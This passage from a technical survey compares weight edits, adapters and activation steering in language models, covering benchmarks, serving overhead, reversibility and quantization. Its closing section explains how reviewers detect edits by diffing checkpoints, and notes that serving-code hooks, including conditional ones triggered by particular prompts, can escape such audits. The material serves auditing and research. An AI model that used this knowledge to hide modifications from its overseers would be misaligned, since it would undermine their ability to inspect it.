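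In the toy model, suppose both fine-tunes raise the upper right entry of component A's matrix from 1 to 2. The first also raises the lower left entry from 1 to 1.5, and the second lowers it to 0.5. The shared change cancels, so $w$ adds 1 to the lower left entry and changes nothing else. With $\lambda=1$, the outputs on the two prompts are 8 and 2, compared with 6 and 2 in the original model. The first fine-tune alone gives 8 and 3, because it also contains the shared change. Real fine-tunes won't make the shared change identically, so it cancels only approximately.

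A weight change might generalize well because its effect varies with the input, unlike that of a constant vector. But fine-tuning also optimizes directly for the desired answers and can change many layers, while difference-of-means steering involves no such optimization and usually acts at one layer. Any of these differences could explain better generalization.

### Separating preference from utility

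Xu and colleagues kept more of these factors equal. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B and one of Qwen 2.5 7B, they trained a full change to the MLP's output matrix, a low-rank adapter for the same matrix, and a vector for the residual stream. They used the same training objectives for all three, then multiplied each change by a factor $m$ to vary its strength.

They measured the results with pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing a concept ($A_p$) and one expressing its opposite ($A_n$), such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They assume that the probability of each answer is the probability of doing the task properly, $P(u)$, times the probability of taking that side:

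$$P(A_p)=P(u)\,P(p),\qquad P(A_n)=P(u)\,P(n),\qquad P(p)+P(n)=1 .$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(u)$, and adding them leaves only $P(u)$. This gives two measures on a log-odds scale:

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P(A_p)+P(A_n)}{1-P(A_p)-P(A_n)} .$$

Suppose the favourable answer starts with a probability of 0.06 and the other with 0.02, and steering lowers these to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20, because the favourable answer is now nine times as probable as the other instead of three times. Utility falls from −2.44 to −4.60. Preference alone does not show that the favourable answer has become less probable.

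The utility measure counts every text except these two as a failure, so utility falls if steering makes the model write an equally good review in different words.

All three kinds of change produced curves of similar shape. Preference rose roughly linearly while $m$ was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near $m=0$ and fell in both directions before levelling off. A small intervention sometimes raised utility slightly.

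Part of this similarity follows from the design of the experiment. Scaling a change $\Delta W$ to one matrix by $m$ adds $m\,\Delta W a$ to the MLP's output, where $a$ is the matrix's input. For a fixed text, $a$ stays the same as $m$ grows because the earlier layers have not changed. In Qwen, where the MLP writes directly to the residual stream, the activation therefore moves along a straight line, as it does with a steering vector. The line's direction varies from token to token under the weight change, whereas a steering vector has the same direction for every token. Fine-tuning that changes many layers wouldn't produce this straight-line movement, so its curves could look different.

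### Why quality falls as strength grows

Xu and colleagues explain the curves with a hypothesis about the activations a model produces on inputs it handles well. They suppose that these lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from that surface. A function $D(m)$, between 0 and 1, describes the average reliability at strength $m$. For positive $m$ it is

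$$D(m)=\left(1+\frac{(m-m_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+},$$

where $m_+$ is the strength at which the line of steered activations meets the surface, and $L_+$ and $p_+$ set how quickly reliability falls beyond it. Three more numbers describe negative $m$. The two measures then follow

$$\text{preference}=(\alpha m+\beta)\,D_p(m)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=\beta' D_u(m)+b' ,$$

with a separate $D$ fitted for each. The number $\alpha$ measures how closely the steering direction matches the direction that determines preference. While $D_p$ is close to 1, preference grows in proportion to $m$. As the activation moves away from the surface, $D_p$ shrinks and cancels further gains. Utility has no term that grows with $m$, so it mostly declines.

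These formulas fit the measurements closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, and Xu and colleagues chose the form of $D$ partly for convenience. They did not measure how far the steered activations were from any surface. They assume that the surface exists, that reliability falls with distance from it, that this drop in reliability causes most of the damage, and that the steering direction has almost no direct effect on utility. Normalization, which limits the effect of a large vector, could also flatten the curves.

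Xu and colleagues also tested how well preference curves fitted on training examples predicted held-out examples from AxBench, a steering benchmark. $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.80 for vectors, between −0.56 and 0.74 for adapters, and between −12.03 and −1.16 for full changes to the matrix. A negative value means that the curve predicts worse than a constant would. The results suggest that the effect of a vector at a given strength is easier to predict, but the test had only eight examples per concept and doesn't show that vectors change behaviour better.

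### The same training at different sites

The table gives their scores for behaviour on ten AxBench concepts. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. RePS is a training objective based on preferences between answers. SPLIT, Xu and colleagues' own objective, trains on both answers to protect utility and adds a penalty until preference exceeds a chosen margin.

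| Change | Gemma: fine-tuning | Gemma: RePS | Gemma: SPLIT | Qwen: fine-tuning | Qwen: RePS | Qwen: SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full change to one matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Steering vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

In Gemma, the three kinds of change scored about the same when trained with the same objective. In Qwen, the vector scored best with every objective. An untrained difference-of-means vector scored only 1.06 in Gemma and 1.00 in Qwen, although it acts in the same place as the trained vectors. In this experiment, training a vector improved its score more than switching from editing activations to editing weights did.

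Each model was tested on only 80 questions, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The full matrix change has thousands of times as many parameters as the vector, and 64 training examples per concept may be too few to train it. Xu and colleagues studied control of single attributes, such as tone, and note that results could differ for long conversations or safety-critical content.

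### Benchmarks with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced this scoring method in *AxBench* and applied it to 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting averaged 0.89, full fine-tuning 0.68 and LoRA 0.62. The best method they class as steering, a trained vector called ReFT-r1, scored 0.54, and difference of means scored 0.24. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, a type of learned dictionary, scored 0.17, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that such vectors can outperform simple baselines.

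The apparent advantage of weights over activations in these results depends partly on how Wu and colleagues group the methods. They count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it edits the residual stream. LoReFT scored 0.74, so the best of the trained methods was an activation intervention. Full fine-tuning was tested only on the smaller model and 20 concepts, so its average isn't strictly comparable with the others.

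The methods also differed in how their strength was set. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every steering vector, chose the best on half of the test instructions and reported its score on the other half. They ran the fine-tuned models only at the strength that training produced. This difference favoured the steering vectors, but they still did worse than the fine-tuned models.

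Prompting does better partly because its effect varies from token to token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared activations with and without a steering prompt and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A constant vector can't reproduce that pattern, so they trained models to imitate the prompt's effect by using each token's activation to set the steering strength there. These models beat earlier activation methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

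In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured a much wider range of side effects. Their benchmark, SteerScope, averages eleven measures of damage, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more damage on average. They then weighted the eleven measures at random a million times. In over 99.8 per cent of these weightings, no other method, including LoRA, beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the share dropped to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger one.

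Prompting isn't necessarily the best choice for every purpose. The version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts at every layer made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did and had a higher combined score, but it caused more side effects. Many of the test tasks also involve getting a model to bring up a topic, which is easy to request in words.

AxBench's scores are approximate. A language model rates the answers, and in AxBench's check the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as closely as people's ratings correlated with one another (0.57).

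*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that the ranking also depends on how specific the request is. Activation methods matched or beat prompting on the broadest version of a concept but fell well behind on more detailed versions, while prompting's performance stayed stable.

### Carrying over to other languages

SteerScope also tests whether an intervention built from English examples works on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the improvement in the combined score over the unmodified model.

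| Method | What it changes | 2B: English | 2B: other languages | 9B: English | 9B: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, all layers | activations | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| LoReFT | activations | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| LoRA | weights | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Full fine-tuning (13 and 15 concepts) | weights | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
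| Difference of means | activations | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

LoRA and LoReFT are the most useful pair to compare. In the smaller model, both had rank 4, acted in the same four layers and were trained on the same positive examples with the same learning rate. LoReFT did better in English, while LoRA did better in the other languages and kept 92 per cent of its improvement, compared with 79 per cent for LoReFT. This agrees with Fierro and Roger's claim, although it is a different kind of test.

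But other rows in the table don't fit the claim. Full fine-tuning kept only 68 per cent of its improvement in the smaller model, while Heyman and Vandeputte's activation method kept 92 per cent. LoRA's advantage over LoReFT may also come from acting at every token rather than only near the start and end of the prompt.

For most methods, the target concept carried over from English to the other languages better than the quality of the answer did. In the smaller model, 11 of the 13 steering methods with a sizeable effect reduced relevance to the instruction more in the other languages than in English, and 9 of the 13 reduced fluency more. Someone who checked only whether the concept appeared would miss this loss of quality.

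### Where the differences come from

The amount of training data can reverse the ranking of LoRA and difference of means. With all 144 training examples per concept, LoRA raised the larger Gemma model's English score by 0.69, while difference of means raised it by 0.35. In a separate SteerScope test with 24 examples, the improvements were 0.09 for LoRA and 0.21 for difference of means. The two tests used somewhat different concepts and sampling settings, but Yang and colleagues also found directly that difference of means needs few examples to reach most of its effect, while LoRA needs more.

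Even with a fixed steering method, the choice of examples affects the result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) used the same intervention in three models and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Success changed substantially, and the best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*, found that larger training sets allow stronger steering, and that the behaviour first increases and then decreases as steering strength grows. A comparison at one badly chosen strength can therefore make a good method look weak.

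SteerScope tried up to 14 strengths for most activation methods but only one for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its results therefore can't show how well a weaker or stronger version of the same weight change would balance the target behaviour against side effects. Xu and colleagues did vary the strength of their weight changes.

The closest control for parameter count comes from diffusion transformers, which generate images and video by removing noise in steps. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) fitted steering vectors and a LoRA of the same size to the same samples, using the same number of training updates, and detected no advantage for the LoRA. On one video model, the vectors recovered 111.9 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and the LoRA recovered 69.7 per cent. These are not language models, but the result shows that a weight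 change isn't automatically better than a steering vector of equal size.

Some differences depend more on which layers an intervention acts on than on whether it edits weights or activations. SteerScope tested Heyman and Vandeputte's method at every layer and at layer 20 alone. In the smaller Gemma model, the improvement in English was 0.95 with all layers and 0.32 with one. In the larger model, it was 1.18 and 0.93. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one, which may explain why the single-layer version did so much worse in the smaller model. So a fine-tune that changes every layer has an advantage over a vector at one layer because it acts on more layers. This may also be why Adila and colleagues' adapters, which act on activations after every block, came close to full fine-tuning.

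Side effects depend on the behaviour as well as the method. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Many effects were asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second even though steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of these effects. An average score over many behaviours can therefore be a poor guide to any one of them.

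*Where to Edit?* found that the better kind of intervention can also depend on which property is being controlled. It tested protein language models, which generate sequences of amino acids instead of words, and compared a weight edit that subtracts a task vector with an activation edit that changes features of a sparse autoencoder. It measured six properties, including electric charge, molecular weight and stability, in proteins from three models. The weight edit controlled some properties better and the activation edit controlled others better, with some consistency across models. Researchers also find the two edits in different ways, so the difference in results may not come from where the edits act. Anyone who wants to control a particular property therefore has reason to test both.

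## Permanence, cost and reversibility

When a weight edit and a hook control a behaviour about equally well, the choice depends on who should get the change, how much computation it adds and how easily someone can undo it. An edited checkpoint (the file of stored weights) adds no computation per token, but everyone who uses the file gets the edit. A hook can be limited to one request or to certain conditions, though only someone who controls the forward pass can install it.

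### Counting the work

Take a model whose stream has 4,096 numbers. Multiplying one token's vector by a square matrix of that width takes about 16.8 million multiplications.

| Change | Extra work per token | Numbers to store |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one site | 4,096 additions | 4,096 |
| Directional ablation at one site | 8,192 multiplications | 4,096 |
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix, kept separate | 65,536 multiplications | 65,536 |
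| Hook that applies a full matrix to the stream | 16.8 million multiplications | 16.8 million |
| Anything merged into the existing weights | none | none beyond the usual file |

The adapter needs $8\times4096$ multiplications to compute $V^\top x$ and the same number to multiply the result by $U$. The last row applies only where an exact merge exists.

Adapters and steering vectors add little computation. Rank-8 adapters on four square attention matrices in each of 32 layers add 8.4 million multiplications per token to the roughly 7 billion that a model with 7 billion weights already does. That is an increase of about 0.1 per cent, and a steering vector adds far less, but measured slowdowns are often much larger.

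### Why a small addition can slow a model down

To generate one token, a GPU runs many short operations, and the time the CPU takes to start each one adds up. So serving systems record a whole forward pass once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it with a single instruction. *Foundry* (2026) reports that generation is noticeably slower without these graphs. But a replay doesn't call Python, so an ordinary PyTorch hook attached after the recording never runs. To use such hooks, the operator has to switch to "eager" mode, in which the CPU starts every operation separately.

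The alternative is to record the intervention as part of the graph. For the token in row $i$ of the batch, the recorded operation can be

$$h_i\;\to\;h_i+m_i\,c\,v ,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if that token's request asked for steering and 0 otherwise. The graph always reads $m_i$ from the same place in memory, so the system can change its value between passes without recording again.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes a system of this kind built on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving system, and compares it with nnsight and TransformerLens, which run in eager mode. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of its own vLLM extension on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All costs in the table are relative to vLLM without steering.

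| Intervention | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer | OrigaMI | 1.2% slower |
| Vector at one layer | nnsight | 154% more time per token |
| Vector at one layer | TransformerLens | 443% more time per token |
| Vector at every layer, many requests at once | EasySteer | 12.3% fewer tokens per second for short outputs, 6.5% for long ones |
| Vector at every layer, one request at a time | EasySteer | 21% fewer for short outputs, 16% for long ones |
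| Three vectors at every layer, one request at a time | EasySteer | 34% fewer for short outputs, 23% for long ones |

Most of the slowdown in nnsight and TransformerLens comes from running without vLLM's optimizations rather than from adding the vector. The slowdown matters less for patching experiments that need only one forward pass. In a test by NDIF's developers, patching 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds in each of four research libraries, including nnsight and TransformerLens.

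The EasySteer paper describes its overhead as modest throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. But a small model serving one request at a time is an unfavourable case, because each forward pass is short and any fixed delay takes up a larger share of it. Blum and colleagues found that, for simple steering, a newer CUDA-graph mode of EasySteer adds about as little overhead as OrigaMI. More complex interventions fall back to a partly eager mode, which lowered throughput by up to 39 per cent.

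Across nine interventions and four models, OrigaMI reduced throughput by 1.84 per cent on average. The slowdown is larger when the hook itself does substantial computation. Running a sparse autoencoder on five layers increased the time per token by 13.5 to 42.8 per cent. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports negligible overhead for fixed vectors in two Gemma models, but its own method, which computes a new adjustment for each token, took 1.52 times as long as the unmodified model at 2 billion parameters and 1.39 times as long at 9 billion.

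### Activations that fast software never stores

Some sites are hard to access because optimized software merges several steps into one. FlashAttention, the usual method of computing attention in serving systems, processes the keys in blocks and never writes the full attention pattern to memory. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) therefore describes editing the full pattern as incompatible with FlashAttention. OrigaMI includes a modified version of FlashAttention that outputs every attention score above a threshold. This increased the time per token by 4.9 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent for recomputing the scores, but it only lets a program read the pattern, not edit it.

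Even the residual stream may not be stored as a single vector. vLLM keeps a block's latest output and the rest of the stream as separate tensors, and *VERS* (2026), which steers reasoning models, explains that its hook has to edit their sum. A hook that adds a constant vector can add it to either tensor, because the sum is the same. Directional ablation of only one tensor, however, can leave some of the direction in the stream. After component B on the toy model's first prompt, the latest output is $(3,0)$, the rest is $(3,3)$ and the stream is $(6,3)$. Removing $(0,1)$ from the latest output alone changes nothing, so the stream still has a 3 in that direction.

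### What serving systems support

Stock vLLM does not let users modify activations, according to Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*. It offers one way to read hidden states, but IBM's *vLLM Hook* page notes that this requires loading a second, smaller model, which leaves less memory for the key-value cache. Anyone who wants to steer in vLLM therefore needs an extension:

- vLLM Hook, from IBM, records steering in the CUDA graph by default and also accepts PyTorch hooks in eager mode.
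- *vLLM-Lens*, from a UK government repository, reads and steers activations across several GPUs, but adding a new kind of hook means editing its source code.
- EasySteer supports both computed and trained interventions, and can limit them to chosen tokens or to one stage of generation.
- OrigaMI offers eight sites per layer and can make one activation decide whether to change another. In one example it reads layer 12 and adds a refusal vector in layers 15 to 23 only if the activation resembles a stored pattern.

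OrigaMI is a prototype. Someone has to place its hooks by hand for each new architecture, and it doesn't strictly isolate the memory of different interventions.

Sun and colleagues cite fixed computation graphs as a reason to turn steering vectors into weight edits, but they concede that engineering could solve the problem. These extensions have largely solved it for simple steering. The argument still applies to people who cannot install extensions, such as customers of a hosted service that accepts only an ordinary model file.

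NDIF, the remote research service, keeps its models loaded between experiments. In its developers' tests, sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and remote patching was faster than local patching for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Users can include weight changes in an experiment, but these apply to a copy of the parameters and leave the shared model unchanged. NDIF offers only open-weight models.

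### Temporary weight edits and permanent hooks

A low-rank adapter is a weight edit, but a server can keep it separate from the original weights and apply it to a single request. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this efficiently. The GPU holds one copy of the original model, and a special operation multiplies each row of a mixed batch by the adapter for its request. This added 2 milliseconds per token, which would be a 10% slowdown for a model that otherwise takes 20 milliseconds per token. *S-LoRA* (2023) extended the approach to thousands of adapters on one machine.

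Storage is a strong reason to keep adapters separate. At 16-bit precision, the rank-8 adapters counted earlier take about 17 megabytes per variant, while a merged checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes. A thousand variants would need about 17 gigabytes as adapters and 14 terabytes as merged models. Merging makes sense when every user should get the same change.

Hooks can persist across sessions when their settings are saved in a file. In vLLM Hook, a configuration file lists the layers, the strength, the steering method and the location of the vector, and a request can override these settings. If the operator loads that file whenever the server starts, every user gets the steered model until someone changes the configuration. NDIF's software also saves an experiment as a text file that others can store, share and run again.

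| How someone deploys the change | Who gets it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited or merged checkpoint | everyone who uses the file | until someone replaces the file |
| Adapter named in a request | that request | until the request ends |
| Steering vector sent with a request | that request | until the request ends |
| Steering vector in the server's default settings | everyone who uses the server | until someone changes the settings |

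One request can also combine the two kinds of change. For example, a request in the vLLM-Lens documentation includes both an adapter and a steering vector.

Shared caches complicate changes that apply to single requests. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can save work by reusing the keys and values it computed for the first prompt. If the server steered only the first request, the reused entries carry the steering into the second. OrigaMI does not yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached beginning. Adapters raise the same problem, so a server has to keep separate cached entries for each adapter and each intervention.

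OrigaMI switches a hook on or off in microseconds while the server keeps running, and an intervention that is switched off adds no measurable overhead. Restarting vLLM to make the same change took 28 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B and 60 seconds with a 32-billion-parameter model, and interrupted every request in progress.

### Undoing a weight edit

The safest way to undo a weight edit is to restore the weights from a saved copy of the original checkpoint, or at least of the matrices that changed. One square matrix of width 4,096 takes about 34 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, so a backup for a ROME-style edit is small.

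Subtracting an edit to undo it is less reliable because of rounding. In the common bfloat16 format, the representable numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart, and those just below 1 are about 0.0039 apart. Adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, so the edit to that weight is lost. Subtracting 0.003 afterwards gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996, so the weight ends up different from its original value.

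Some edits also destroy information. Directional ablation stores $PW$ in place of $W$, where $P$ removes the direction $v$, and many different matrices $W$ give the same $PW$. Someone who has only the edited matrix and $v$ cannot recover the original. But since

$$W=PW+v\,(v^\top W),$$

it is enough to save the row vector $v^\top W$, which has 4,096 numbers for a square matrix of that width. In the toy model, removing $(0,1)$ from what component A writes erases the lower row of its matrix, $(1,0)$, and saving that row makes the edit reversible.

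When an editor has made several edits to one matrix, removing an early one can spoil a later one. Suppose $\Delta W_2$ was computed with $\Delta W_1$ already in place, so that $(W+\Delta W_1+\Delta W_2)k_2=v_2$. After removal of the first edit,

$$(W+\Delta W_2)\,k_2=v_2-\Delta W_1k_2 .$$

The second fact keeps its intended value only if the first edit did not affect the second fact's key. Otherwise the editor has to restore the original weights and recompute the remaining edits.

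### Quantization and later fine-tuning

Operators often quantize a model, rounding its weights to a small set of values to save memory. Zhu and Khalili say that steering folded into the weights works with existing quantization software. This compatibility doesn't guarantee that the edit keeps its exact effect after rounding.

The toy edit from the section on editing weights changed the lower row of A's matrix from $(1,0)$ to $(0.2,-0.4)$, which lowered the output on the first prompt from 6 to 4. If we round every entry to the nearest multiple of 0.5, that row becomes $(0,-0.5)$ and the output is 3.5. The same rounding leaves the original matrix, and its output of 6, unchanged. It would erase a smaller edit that raised an entry from 1 to 1.2.

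Small edits to a large weight matrix can partly survive quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values. Suppose the original weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, and an edit raises each weight by a tenth of the gap between them. About one weight in ten then rounds up to the next allowed value and the rest round as before, so the average change is still a tenth of the gap. An output that sums over thousands of weights can therefore keep much of the edit, with some added noise. An exact ablation becomes approximate, because rounding errors can put back a little of the removed direction. Anyone editing weights should therefore test the edited model both before and after quantizing it.

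A steering vector or a separate adapter can stay in 16-bit precision while the rest of the model is quantized to four bits. This avoids rounding the vector or adapter, but the quantized model's activations differ slightly from those the researcher used to design the intervention.

Later fine-tuning can also weaken an edit. If fine-tuning adds $\tau$ to an edited matrix, the output for the edited key becomes

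$$(W+\Delta W+\tau)\,k_*=v_*+\tau k_* .$$

Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers so that the subject no longer produces the key $k_*$. Ordinary training doesn't specifically protect the edited fact unless the new training data includes it. Removed knowledge can return, as it did in Boglioni and colleagues' unlearning tests. A steering vector in a separate file doesn't change, but it was designed for the old model, so its effect on the new one needs testing too.

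### What a reviewer can find in the checkpoint

An outside reviewer who has both the original and the released checkpoints can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix. The rank of each difference often suggests the editing method.

| Change | Difference between the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| ROME edit | rank one, in a single MLP output matrix |
| MEMIT edit | in several neighbouring MLP output matrices, with rank at most the number of facts |
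| Directional ablation everywhere | rank one in every matrix that writes to the stream, always along the same direction |
| Merged rank-8 adapter | rank at most 8 in each matrix it covers |
| Steering vector stored as a bias | a new or altered bias |
| Adapter loaded per request | none |
| Hook in the serving code | none |

Rounding adds a little noise to every entry, so the reviewer looks for a few large singular values above many small ones. To find the inputs that a rank-one edit $u\,k^\top$ affects most, the reviewer can run ordinary texts through the model and list those where $k\cdot x$ is largest.

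This comparison requires the original checkpoint. Even with it, fine-tuning or quantization after the edit can hide the edit among larger differences. Also, in a model where rotating the residual stream has no effect, a rotated checkpoint differs from the original almost everywhere but behaves the same.

If the change is in the serving code, a reviewer who compares checkpoints will find no difference, even if the server steers every answer. Response speed is also unlikely to reveal the change when steering slows responses by only one or two per cent. To find it, the reviewer needs the serving code, its configuration files, any adapters and a record of the settings attached to each request.

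A reviewer without that access can run the checkpoint in an unmodified system and compare its answers with those of the deployed service. Blum and colleagues ran a similar check on OrigaMI and found that its output matched plain vLLM's token for token when no steering was active. The comparison works only if both systems use the same settings and choose tokens without randomness. It can miss a conditional hook, because the answers differ only on prompts that trigger it. Logs from inside the server are stronger evidence. In *VERS*, audits of the steering sites and replays of the runs confirmed that the hook had acted at the intended tokens.
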